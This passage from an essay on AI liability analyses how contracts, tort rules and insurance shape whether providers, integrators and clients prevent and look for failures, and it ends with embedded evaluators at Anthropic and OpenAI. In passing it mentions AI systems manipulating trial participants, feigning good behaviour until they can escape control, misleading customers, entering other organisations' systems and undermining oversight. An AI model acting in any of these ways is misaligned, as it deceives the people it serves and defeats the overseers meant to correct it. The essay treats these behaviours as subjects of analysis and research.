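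The clause is more dangerous for a client buying AI, because the client can be left short even if every company is solvent. Suppose the integrator's contract limits it to its own share, whether or not the others are liable to the supplier. If the provider is responsible for half of the £180,000, the supplier recovers £90,000 from the integrator and has nobody to sue for the rest. The supplier should refuse the clause unless the provider gives it a direct promise. The clause does not bind an injured patient who never agreed to it.

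## Sharing liability so that each party takes care

How companies divide the loss from one failure also affects how much they spend on preventing the next. A company that will bear none of the loss has little reason to pay for even a cheap safeguard. Lawyers and economists worked out most of the theory for car crashes and factory accidents. It is harder to apply to AI products, because the model provider, the integrator and the client can each prevent only some of the losses.

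### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

The American law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution only if it costs less than the loss it would prevent. The court only has to pick the party best placed to decide which precautions are worth taking, rather than decide that itself.

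Suppose 100 electricity suppliers use refund agents built on the same model, and each loses £100,000 a year to improper refunds. Each of the three parties can take one measure to prevent these losses. Each measure stops different improper refunds, so the savings add up.

| Party | Measure | Cost a year | Losses prevented a year | Share of losses at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trains the model to resist persistent customers | £1 million in total | £50,000 per client, £5 million in total | Over 20% |
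| Integrator | Adds a second model that checks refunds | £10,000 per client | £30,000 per client | Over 33.3% |
| Client | Has staff review unusual payments | £5,000 | £15,000 | Over 33.3% |

The last column is the cost divided by the saving. If the provider bears 10 per cent of the losses, its £1 million measure saves it only £500,000, so it won't take the measure. At 30 per cent, the measure saves it £1.5 million, so it will.

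The provider is the cheapest avoider because it spends 20p for each pound of losses it prevents, while the integrators and clients spend about 33p. But if the provider bears all the losses, the integrators and clients have no reason to take precautions. Their measures would prevent another £45,000 of losses per client each year at a cost of £15,000, so making the provider bear everything wastes a net £3 million a year across the 100 clients.

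The provider's incentive to take its measure depends heavily on how many clients use the model. With 1,000 clients, the provider would need to bear only 2 per cent of the losses for the measure to be worth its cost. With ten, the measure would cost £1 million and prevent £500,000 of losses, so it would not be worth taking however the losses were shared.

### When the shares do not fit

The three minimum shares add up to about 87 per cent, so a contract can give all three parties a financial reason to take care. If the provider bears 25 per cent, the integrator 35 and the client 40, each party saves more than it spends. Under "as is" terms, the provider's share is close to zero, so it has little reason to take the measure with the best return unless customers will pay more for a safer model.

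If the client's review costs £8,000 instead of £5,000, it is still worth doing because it prevents £15,000 of losses, but the client must bear over 53 per cent of the losses to gain from it. The three parties' minimum shares then add up to about 107 per cent, so no division of the losses gives all of them a financial reason to take care. Even if the provider and integrator bear only their minimum shares, the client is left with about 47 per cent and would spend £8,000 to save itself £7,000.

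Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) describes the general problem. If several people produce something together and split the proceeds, each gets only part of the benefit of working harder. Likewise, if three parties each bear a third of the losses, each stops spending on prevention once another pound would prevent less than £3 of losses, although the group would gain from spending until another pound prevented only £1. This is harder to see in the table, where each measure is either taken or not, because some measures prevent so much loss that they are worth paying for even with a third of the benefit.

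One way round the limit is to make the parties pay more in total than the victim lost, with the excess going to somebody outside the group, as with a regulator's fine. If an improper refund costs the client £2,000 and a regulator also fines the provider and the integrator £2,000 each, each of the three bears a cost equal to the whole loss. But few regulators will take an interest in refunds. If the client collected the extra money instead, it would profit from failures and might stop trying to prevent them.

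### Paying for one's own omissions

A fault rule avoids the limit at lower cost. A party that skips its measure bears the losses the measure would have prevented, rather than a fixed share of all losses, and a party that takes its measure owes nothing. A client that skips the £8,000 review loses £15,000 that it cannot claim from anyone, so it pays for the review. The integrator spends £10,000 to avoid owing £30,000, and the provider spends £1 million to avoid owing £5 million. All three take their measures, and the client bears the remaining £5,000 of losses.

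Steven Shavell and other economists of accident law reached this result for negligence generally, provided that courts set the standard of care at the right level. That condition is hard to meet, because someone has to know which measures are worth their cost, and whoever claims the money has to prove that a measure was missing and how many refunds it would have stopped. If two safeguards would catch the same refunds, the contract also has to specify which party should install one. A fault rule therefore suits measures that the parties can list when they sign, such as a refund limit or a staff review. It does little about dangers that nobody has listed. A fixed share of the losses gives each party at least some reason to act on those.

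*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade association BSA, argues that each company's responsibilities should depend on its role, because each company sees and controls only part of the product. BSA points out that privacy laws already distinguish between companies that decide how to use personal data and those that process it on instructions.

This fits the table well, since each measure there belongs naturally to one role. The argument is weaker where it assumes that what a company can see is fixed. A provider that does not know how its model performs in refund agents could ask integrators for that information, or pay for it. The paper is also about duties, and a duty changes a company's behaviour only if breaking it has consequences for the company. If a provider has a duty to train its model to resist persistent customers, but its contract excludes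 all liability for refunds that result from failing to do so, it has much the same incentive as a provider with no duty.

### A weak safety floor can lower safety

Legislators and clients often set rules only for the finished product, because that is what causes the harm. Two economic studies reach different conclusions about how the model provider will respond.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a simple game between a "generalist" that develops a technology and a "specialist" that adapts it to one trade. They agree how to split the revenue, then the generalist invests, and then the specialist does. Some specialists add work of their own, some sell the technology as it is, and some decline it.

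In a later paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) asked what happens if a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number, a safer product earns more, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose two parties share revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, and adding *x* units costs a party ½*x*². Each party gains 1 from another unit, and the marginal cost is *x*, so each adds one unit. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each party receives 2, spends ½ and keeps 1.5.

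The regulator now requires specialists to deliver safety of at least 1.8. The product's safety was already 2, but the rule lowers it to 1.8 because the generalist can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 1.8 units. This costs the specialist 1.62 and leaves it with 0.18, barely enough to make the product worth selling. The generalist receives 1.8 and spends nothing, which is better than the 1.5 it kept before.

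With these numbers, any floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, because the generalist does better by investing as before. A floor of 2.2 raises safety to 2.2 but leaves the specialist with no profit, because the generalist contributes only the 0.1 or so needed to keep the specialist from giving up. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, for every fixed division of revenue that gives both parties a share, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety.

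Floors on both parties can work much better. If the generalist must reach 1.1 and the finished product 2.2, each party keeps about 1.6, so both are better off and the product is safer. They didn't do this voluntarily because of Holmström's problem. Each party receives only half the revenue from its own work, so it does only half the work that would be best for the two together. If both added 2 units, safety would be 4 and each would keep 2. But neither can trust the other to do the extra work once the revenue split is settled, unless floors require it of both.

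In a numerical example with three specialists using one technology, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety for two of them. A floor is not a liability rule, but a strict promise from the integrator alone could have a similar effect. If the provider knows that integrators must pay for every refund above an agreed rate, it can leave them to add the safeguards. The provider trains one model for everybody, so it would not cut its own safety work because of one strict contract, but it might if such contracts became normal.

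The game also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. That is realistic for improper refunds, which an integrator can stop with a payment limit. It is much less realistic when an agent misleads customers about why it refused a refund, because no setting in the refund tool can prevent this. The backfiring effect is therefore most plausible for failures that integrators can catch, where a provider's neglect also does the least damage.

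### A provider that does too little

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety data to train on. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model, adds its own safety data and competes for customers. In the main version, only the firms pay for accidents.

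Accidents become rarer as the provider and the firms collect more data, but the provider's data is less relevant to each firm than the firm's own. If the provider collects *n* examples and a firm collects *k*, the firm's product is as safe as if it had *k* + *n*^ρ examples of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, the provider's 10,000 examples improve a firm's safety only as much as 100 of its own, but every firm benefits from them.

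Each firm aims for a target level of safety and collects whatever data it still needs after the provider's work. If the provider does more, the firm does less, but the total never falls. Competition tends to make firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals.

The provider may spend too little on safety, because its fee captures only part of what that work is worth to the firms. With a subscription fee, equal bargaining power and ρ of 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are also collecting some. Each firm then makes up the difference itself, so the products are no less safe, but the firms pay many times for work the provider could have done once. Together they would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but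 each firm bargains alone and would benefit from the improvement even if the others paid for it.

In this study, a floor on the firms' products does not lead either side to cut its spending, and it has no effect if it is below what the firms would do anyway. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier result to that study's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events seems particularly important. In the earlier game, the parties fix their shares of revenue before the generalist invests, so the generalist loses nothing by leaving the work to the specialist. In Tsoy's study, they agree on the fee after the investment, and a firm that has to do more of the work will pay less for the model.

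Real contracts fall between these two. Most integrators pay a non-negotiable published price, but they can switch to a rival provider if its model needs fewer safeguards. Backfiring is more likely where integrators are locked in to one provider.

An appendix considers what happens if the provider becomes liable too. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's safety spending or profit changes. Adding new liability on top of the old makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety work, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages it. The first effect is larger if safety work can prevent most of the new costs.

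These conclusions apply to frequent, minor errors like improper refunds. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, assumes the AI is only modestly better than what it replaced, and treats all firms as alike.

### When a change of price undoes the law

The finding that moving liability changes nothing is a version of an argument the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960. If the parties can bargain easily, they will agree on the cheapest precautions whoever is liable, and adjust the price to compensate. This holds in Tsoy's appendix partly because the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety work as well as the fee. An integrator seldom bargains with a large provider in this way.

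In the earlier example, an integrator's £10,000 check prevents £30,000 of refunds. If the law moves those losses from the integrator to the provider, the provider will want to charge another £30,000 a year for the model. If it can verify that an integrator has installed the check, it can waive the increase for that integrator, which will then spend £10,000 to avoid paying £30,000, as it did when it bore the losses itself. If the provider can't verify this, every integrator pays the increase whether or not it installs the check. Integrators then still bear the loss through the higher price, but have no financial reason to spend £10,000 preventing it.

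If integrators bear the losses instead, they could pay the provider to improve the model. The provider's £1 million measure would cost £10,000 per client across the 100 clients and save £50,000 per client. But an integrator that refuses to contribute gets the improved model anyway. The provider can solve this by selling the safer version separately at a higher price. This works well when buyers can tell that it is safer, but the difference between one failure in 20,000 and one in 40,000 is hard to see before buying.

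Bargaining also cannot protect people who are not part of it. The patient whose home medical assistant agreed that she could stop taking her blood thinner had no say in the contract between the provider and the integrator. If neither company were liable to her, they would gain nothing by agreeing on a safer and more expensive product. The total the companies owe outsiders therefore matters even where they can easily rearrange who pays it.

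Some proposals would limit how far the parties can shift liability by contract. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as an event that kills 100 people or does $1 billion of property damage. The bill would exempt integrators and clients from this liability and void any contract that made them indemnify the developer.

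A developer could still charge more for its models, but this would matter less than an indemnity. A developer that charges more still loses money when its model causes a disaster, while one with a reliable indemnity does not. The exemption is riskier because an integrator may be the only company able to keep a dangerous tool away from the model. But the Future of Life Institute would leave existing negligence claims in place, so a careless integrator could still have to pay.

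### Strict liability or negligence

Strict liability gives a company more reason than negligence does to consider every way of reducing harm, including selling less or launching later. Ramakrishnan illustrates this standard argument, which comes from Shavell, with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shops because it is prettier. Each extra mile adds to the danger for pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would take the longer route only if the view were worth the added risk.

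In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which people are liable even if they take reasonable care. A court that hears a negligence claim will ask whether the developer did the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe, a developer can follow best practice and still release something dangerous. Developers also understand their models better than regulators do, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should play the leading role in AI governance, whereas Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had seen it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived.

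Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent. In 2014, for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Society does not tolerate the release of a model that might do serious harm in the way it tolerates scenic detours. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

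This is a good answer for dangerous models. It is less convincing for ordinary losses, because no court would find it negligent to release a model that grants one improper refund in 20,000 conversations. A provider that has taken every expected precaution can ignore the remaining improper refunds, and only strict liability or a contractual share of the losses would make it take them into account.

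The best argument against strict liability is that it can make a developer pay for harm that somebody else could have prevented. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its model to turn into a diagnostic tool for rare diseases. The university fine-tunes it carelessly and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If the developer were strictly liable, it might refuse to share its models for such purposes, and patients would lose a useful tool. Giving developers a defence when another party's carelessness caused the harm would answer much of this objection. The EU's Product Liability Directive already gives component makers a limited version of this defence.

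Strict liability can also discourage safeguards if courts misapply it. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) considers the American rule on products that malfunction, meaning that they do not do what the manufacturer plainly intended. Developers usually write AI safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful answer that gets through is then a malfunction, however good the filter, and the developer is strictly liable for it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A toymaker that had promised no filtering might escape such a claim, while a competitor whose filter stopped 99 per cent of harmful answers would be liable for the rest. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the toy was reasonably safe as a whole.

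### Companies that cannot pay

Liability affects a company's decisions only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose the integrator whose ten clients would lose £2.5 million from a bad model update has £1 million in assets. Each year there is a one in ten chance of such an update. A safeguard costing £50,000 a year would reduce the damage to £1.5 million, so it is worth buying because it prevents an average of £100,000 of losses a year. Under strict liability the integrator won't buy it, because a bad update would bankrupt it with or without the safeguard.

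Under a negligence rule, however, an integrator that installs the safeguard owes nothing, provided the safeguard is what a competent integrator would install. It then spends £50,000 a year to avoid a one in ten chance of losing £1 million, an expected loss of £100,000. Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning, familiar from Shavell's work on defendants who cannot pay, to defend negligence for the largest AI risks. A company's lawyers can tell its managers that good precautions offer some protection from ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

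Ramakrishnan's own figures also show the argument's limits. In the example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three levels of precaution and might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus the developer's expected liability if strictly liable | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
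| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses basic precautions, for a total cost of $60 million. If a court would excuse a developer that took advanced precautions, the developer chooses those instead, because its total cost falls to $50 million. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability here. But comprehensive precautions are best for everyone, and if a court required them, the developer would still take only basic ones, because it would rather risk bankruptcy than spend $200 million. No rule that limits liability to the company's assets would change this, because the developer's expected liability is just $100 million even if it takes no precautions.

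Weil accepts that bankruptcy weakens strict liability and proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system might do far worse. The court would make the company pay for the risk of that larger disaster as well as for the injuries. This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. To cover a $200 billion risk with awards of $500 million, courts would need about 400 near misses for every disaster. Weil concedes this, and also notes that a system aware of its situation might behave well until it could escape human control, in which case the most dangerous alignment failures could produce the fewest warnings.

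Compulsory insurance deals with the problem more directly. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which introduces a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the developer in the table had to carry $50 billion of cover, and its insurer could check its precautions and charged a premium equal to the expected payout, the premium would be $500 million with basic precautions and $50 million with comprehensive ones, so the developer would choose the comprehensive ones.

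Insurers probably would not sell so much cover for a risk they can barely estimate. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) criticises the usual case for strict liability for neglecting the cost of insurance, and warns that strict liability could harm the people it is supposed to protect. Expensive insurance raises the price of the product, so patients might be unable to afford a medical assistant that would help them. The objection is weaker for the integrator with ten clients, which needs only £2.5 million of cover and can show an insurer its refund records.

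## Sharing liability so that each party looks for failures

A company can prevent or insure against a failure much more easily once somebody has found it. The electricity supplier can count its improper refunds, but many alignment failures appear only when someone tests for them. The company best placed to run the test may be better off not knowing the result. Once it knows about a defect, it has to pay for the repair or defend its decision not to, and anyone who sues can use its test report as evidence.

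### The cost of finding out

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a defect that would cause £10 million of harm. If the provider didn't look for the defect, claimants would win only 40 per cent of the time, because they often couldn't prove what caused their losses or that the provider had been careless. The provider's expected liability would be £400,000. A test costs £100,000 and repairing the defect would cost £5 million, so testing and any repair have an expected cost of £600,000. The provider doesn't test because that would cost it more than the expected liability, although the expected harm is £1 million.

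If failing to test made the provider liable in every case, its expected liability would rise to £1 million and it would test. With these figures, it would test if its chance of being liable were above 60 per cent.

Making the test cheaper would not persuade the provider to run it. Even if the test were free, the provider would expect to spend £500,000 on repairs to avoid £400,000 of liability. If the cost of the repair fell to £2 million, however, testing and repair would together cost £300,000 on average, and the provider would test. An integrator that can add a limit to a tool therefore has less incentive to stay ignorant than a provider that has to correct the model itself.

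The example assumes that a provider that finds the defect will repair it, because it would almost certainly lose in court if it had known and done nothing. If the provider could hide the result, claimants would still win only 40 per cent of the time, and it would rather risk an expected £4 million than spend £5 million. Heavier liability for ignoring a known defect therefore makes companies repair the defects they find, but it also discourages them from looking.

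### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, described the same problem in the chemical industry. An American who sues over a toxic product must produce research showing that the product can cause the illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, since it knows the ingredients and may keep them secret. If it does none, the claimant usually has no case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it finds a danger, it has produced evidence for the claimant. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose research was state of the art, but claimants can usually sue elsewhere, and a manufacturer whose research falls slightly short loses the protection.

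No toxicity research existed for over 80 per cent of the chemicals in commerce. This figure is good evidence that companies did not test, but weaker evidence of why. Wagner also blames weak regulation and a market that doesn't reward testing, and notes that nobody appeared to have measured how liability rules affect safety testing for slow-acting harms.

The argument applies mainly to illnesses that appear years after exposure, because people can prove sudden injuries more easily. Many AI failures are more like sudden injuries, since a transcript or payment record shows what the agent did. Others are more like the delayed illnesses. If a chatbot's flattery slowly worsens its users' decisions, no single transcript will prove it. Somebody would have to compare the records of thousands of users, which the provider holds.

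Economists have been more hopeful about strict liability. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about their risks, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. A company that pays for all the harm it causes gains from any information that helps it avoid harm. Under negligence, the incentive depends on whether courts consider only the company's precautions or also whether it investigated its risks.

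Wagner objects that Shavell assumed victims could prove their claims without the company's research. In the example, claimants lose 60 per cent of the time. If that is because they can't prove carelessness, strict liability removes the need to prove it and the provider tests, but strict liability changes little if they can't prove what caused the harm. A strict promise should therefore work well for improper refunds, which the supplier can prove from its own records, and badly for the slow effects of flattery.

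Insurance can weaken the incentive to look for failures. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its product is can buy cover priced for the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that its risk is high and have to pay more for precautions and premiums. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company with access to insurance can be better off uninformed under either strict liability or negligence. An insurer could counter this by refusing cover to companies that have not run certain tests.

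### Do lawsuits discourage AI developers from looking?

Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits give companies a reason not to investigate their products, in addition to the risk of bad publicity. A test result can help a claimant prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, and proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Such proof can hurt the company even under strict liability, because juries tend to award more against a company that knew. This is especially worrying for AI because the companies that might be sued have so much of the expertise needed to discover new dangers.

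The incentive can also affect how a developer releases its model. If the developer publishes the weights and a criminal uses them in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. If it sells access through an API instead, they may be able to prove this from its logs. The developer can therefore face less liability for the riskier release. Ramakrishnan points out that a negligence rule lets a court penalise a careless choice of release method, whereas strict liability provides no such way to offset the incentive.

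Ramakrishnan goes a little too far in saying that AI development has no equivalent to the regulators that can demand tests and reports from makers of cars and chemicals. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols, as the article's notes mention. But those laws concern the most serious dangers and would not make anyone look for improper refunds.

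One reply is that careful testing is a defence. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit over their son's suicide, OpenAI relies on its testing of GPT-4o before release, which it says included state-of-the-art tests on users' mental health. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers can improve safety and reduce costs by documenting how they manage risks. American courts consider whether conduct was reasonable, not just whether it was common, so even a voluntary standard can affect their decisions.

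A company can also be negligent in failing to learn about a risk. Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri chemical plant had failed to monitor and record its toxic releases, so its neighbours could not prove exactly what they had been exposed to. The court still ruled for them, because the company's conduct had made that proof impossible.

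Both replies are strongest for dangers that the industry already recognises. A court could easily find a developer careless for not testing for flattery now, but it could hardly do so for a failure that nobody has yet described. Liability therefore encourages developers to run familiar tests but does much less to make them look for unknown failures, which is more valuable while so many of the dangers are poorly understood.

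There is little evidence from AI companies that fear of liability discourages testing. Ramakrishnan relies on incentives and on experience with toxic substances, and gives no example of an AI developer that skipped a test for fear of a lawsuit. The lawsuits over GPT-4o allege that OpenAI hurried to launch a day before Google's Gemini. If so, the cause was competition. OpenAI also published its account of the flattering update, and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in which Claude entered other organisations' systems. Fear of liability evidently doesn't keep companies silent about everything, though outsiders can't count the failures that companies never looked for.

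An integrator might hesitate to ask for a provider's full test results because what it learns could be used against it in a lawsuit. In one complaint, the claimants allege that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. They would have had less to allege against Microsoft if it had never reviewed the release.

### Making ignorance more expensive

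Wagner proposed a minimum list of tests. If a manufacturer had not done them, a seriously ill person who had been exposed to the product would no longer have to prove that it caused the illness, and the manufacturer would instead have to prove that it did not. A company that had done comprehensive tests and found its product safe would be immune from such claims. Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), again argues that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

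Somebody would have to keep an AI version of the list up to date. A company that had finished the listed tests would also have little reason to run more, particularly if an early result looked bad. The EU's Product Liability Directive already lets courts presume a defect if a company withholds evidence, but if the company never ran a test, it has no results to withhold.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example, doubling the damages to £20 million would raise the provider's expected liability from £400,000 to £800,000, so the provider would test. Legislatures could also impose extra damages on developers that had not hired independent evaluators, and could make their directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that such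 changes would be enough and concludes that regulators or independent experts need legal power to check what developers investigate.

### What each party would look for

The provider can see patterns that no single client can. A failure that happens once in two million conversations would probably not appear in the electricity supplier's first year, but would happen about 50 times a year across 100 clients of that size. However, the provider can't recognise an improper refund without knowing the refund policy, and may not have the right to read its customers' conversations.

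The integrator can test the whole product before the client buys it, but it may lose the sale if the result is bad. Suppose one integrator tells the electricity supplier that its agent grants an improper refund once in 20,000 conversations, and a rival says that it knows of no failures. The rival may win the contract because it hasn't looked for any. The supplier can avoid this by making every bidder run the same test and rejecting any that refuses.

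The client sees which payments were wrong and which customers complained, but it may keep quiet if its own staff had switched off a safeguard. A client that discovers improper refunds and lets them continue also generally can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, so knowing about a failure can reduce its compensation.

The table compares how different divisions of liability would affect what the parties look for. These are inferences from their incentives, not measured results.

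| Who bears the loss | What someone has good reason to look for | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Model tendencies that cause provable losses in many products | Faults in instructions and tools, and model tendencies that victims could not prove |
| Integrator | Faults in its own product, including how the model behaves in it | Rare tendencies visible only in many integrators' records |
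| Client | Losses in its own accounts | Their causes, and harm to customers who don't complain |
| Each party according to fault | Failures covered by expected tests, and the other parties' mistakes | Failures that a party's own unrequired tests might reveal |
| Integrator repairs free of charge, with reduced liability for defects it reports early | Failures that appear during the period | Failures that appear later, and model tendencies if the provider gets no similar terms |

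If one party bears all the liability, the other two have little reason to look for failures, even though each has information that the first lacks. Dividing liability by fault is better, but any internal test could then become evidence in a dispute, so each party has reason to investigate the others and keep few records of its own. Reducing a party's liability when it reports a failure early directly addresses the fear of producing such evidence, so it seems the best starting point for integrators and clients.

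### Rewarding an early report

Suppose the integrator notices that the refund agent has granted 30 more improper refunds than promised, costing the supplier £60,000. If the integrator reports this, it owes the £60,000 and spends £10,000 on a repair, a total of £70,000. If it says nothing, the loss will grow to £120,000 over the next few months, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the supplier will find out and claim. Saying nothing has an expected cost of £48,000, so the integrator keeps quiet.

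The contract could instead reduce the integrator's liability by three-quarters if it reports a defect within a week of discovering it and repairs it free of charge. Reporting would then cost the integrator £25,000, and it would choose to report. The supplier would bear £45,000 of its loss, compared with an expected £72,000 if the integrator kept quiet. The contract should give no reduction for a defect that the integrator knew about at handover, and should remove the liability cap for any defect that it hid. Otherwise the integrator could build carelessly and still reduce its liability by reporting the defects.

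Sharing the cost of repairs can have a similar effect on a provider. In the earlier example, if the provider's customers agreed to pay half of the £5 million repair, testing would cost the provider £350,000 on average, and the provider would test. If those customers would otherwise suffer the harm, they gain too, because they would expect to pay £250,000 instead of bearing £600,000 of losses they couldn't recover. A large group of customers would find this hard to organise, though, since each could leave the others to pay.

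Aviation has long had a scheme of this kind. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. This is only a partial precedent for companies that owe each other money, because the scheme doesn't cover compensation and pilots have a personal interest in safe flights.

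### Telling the other customers

One client's report is most valuable to clients that haven't noticed the problem yet. In the earlier example of a bad model update, each client lost nearly £2,500 a day in extra refunds. If 100 clients use the same model and the provider warns them all a week sooner, they could together save about £1.7 million. The client that reported the problem would get only a hundredth of that saving, so it has little reason to spend money on investigating. Contracts can require each client to report unusual failures to its integrator, the integrator to pass the reports to the provider, and the provider to warn its other customers.

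Product safety law already contains such duties. The American statutes that Ramakrishnan cites require companies to disclose hazards and let regulators order recalls of consumer goods and cars. When the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply, a company that finds its system breaks them will have to correct it and inform the clients that use it. Those clients will have to report serious incidents to the company. An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't high-risk, so the clients that use it will have to rely on their contracts.

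Some contracts instead restrict what customers may test or publish. Oracle, the database company, has long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. A similar term in a model provider's contract could stop an integrator from warning anybody that a model gives in to insistent customers. Providers reasonably worry that publishing an argument that wins refunds would teach other people to use it. Software security researchers commonly handle a similar risk by telling the company about a flaw first and publishing after about 90 days. An AI contract could follow this practice while letting the integrator warn its own clients immediately.

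### Protecting outside researchers

Researchers with no contract to protect can look for failures that none of the three parties wants to find, though the companies may not welcome their work. Wagner (2004) found in *Commons Ignorance* that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing information that might incriminate them and spend money to discredit public research.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime statute for good-faith security research. This policy protects someone who looks for a security flaw to get it fixed, but less clearly someone who spends a week persuading an AI customer-service agent to pay refunds. It also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Providers and integrators can promise not to do either to researchers who avoid unnecessary damage, protect private data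 and report what they find. The electricity supplier should also require researchers to return any money they obtain.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outsider who tests only a finished model can miss problems that arose earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks come from a company's own use of a model before release, and that many of these risks depend on how the company monitors the model. Apollo therefore calls for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

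In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

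OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can publicly explain what limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers can judge how much to trust a clean report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring.

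OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

These arrangements are voluntary, so evaluators can apply only limited pressure. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point seems the most serious, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A law that made access compulsory, or extra damages for developers without evaluators, would discourage companies from ending the arrangement after a bad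 report.

Anthropic is also working with a commercial evaluator, Accenture, which helps businesses and governments use AI, much as an integrator does. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture may know better than a research group how models fail in real businesses, but it also has more business to lose by criticising a model. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators.

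It is too early to know whether embedded evaluators will find failures that the laboratories would have missed. The pilots also concentrate on the models and the companies that train them, so none of the evaluators will see the electricity supplier's refund tool, and a published report may leave out details that the tool's integrator needs. The integrator should therefore ask the provider to promise to pass on any finding, from its own staff or an evaluator, that a model gives in to pressure or misleads users.
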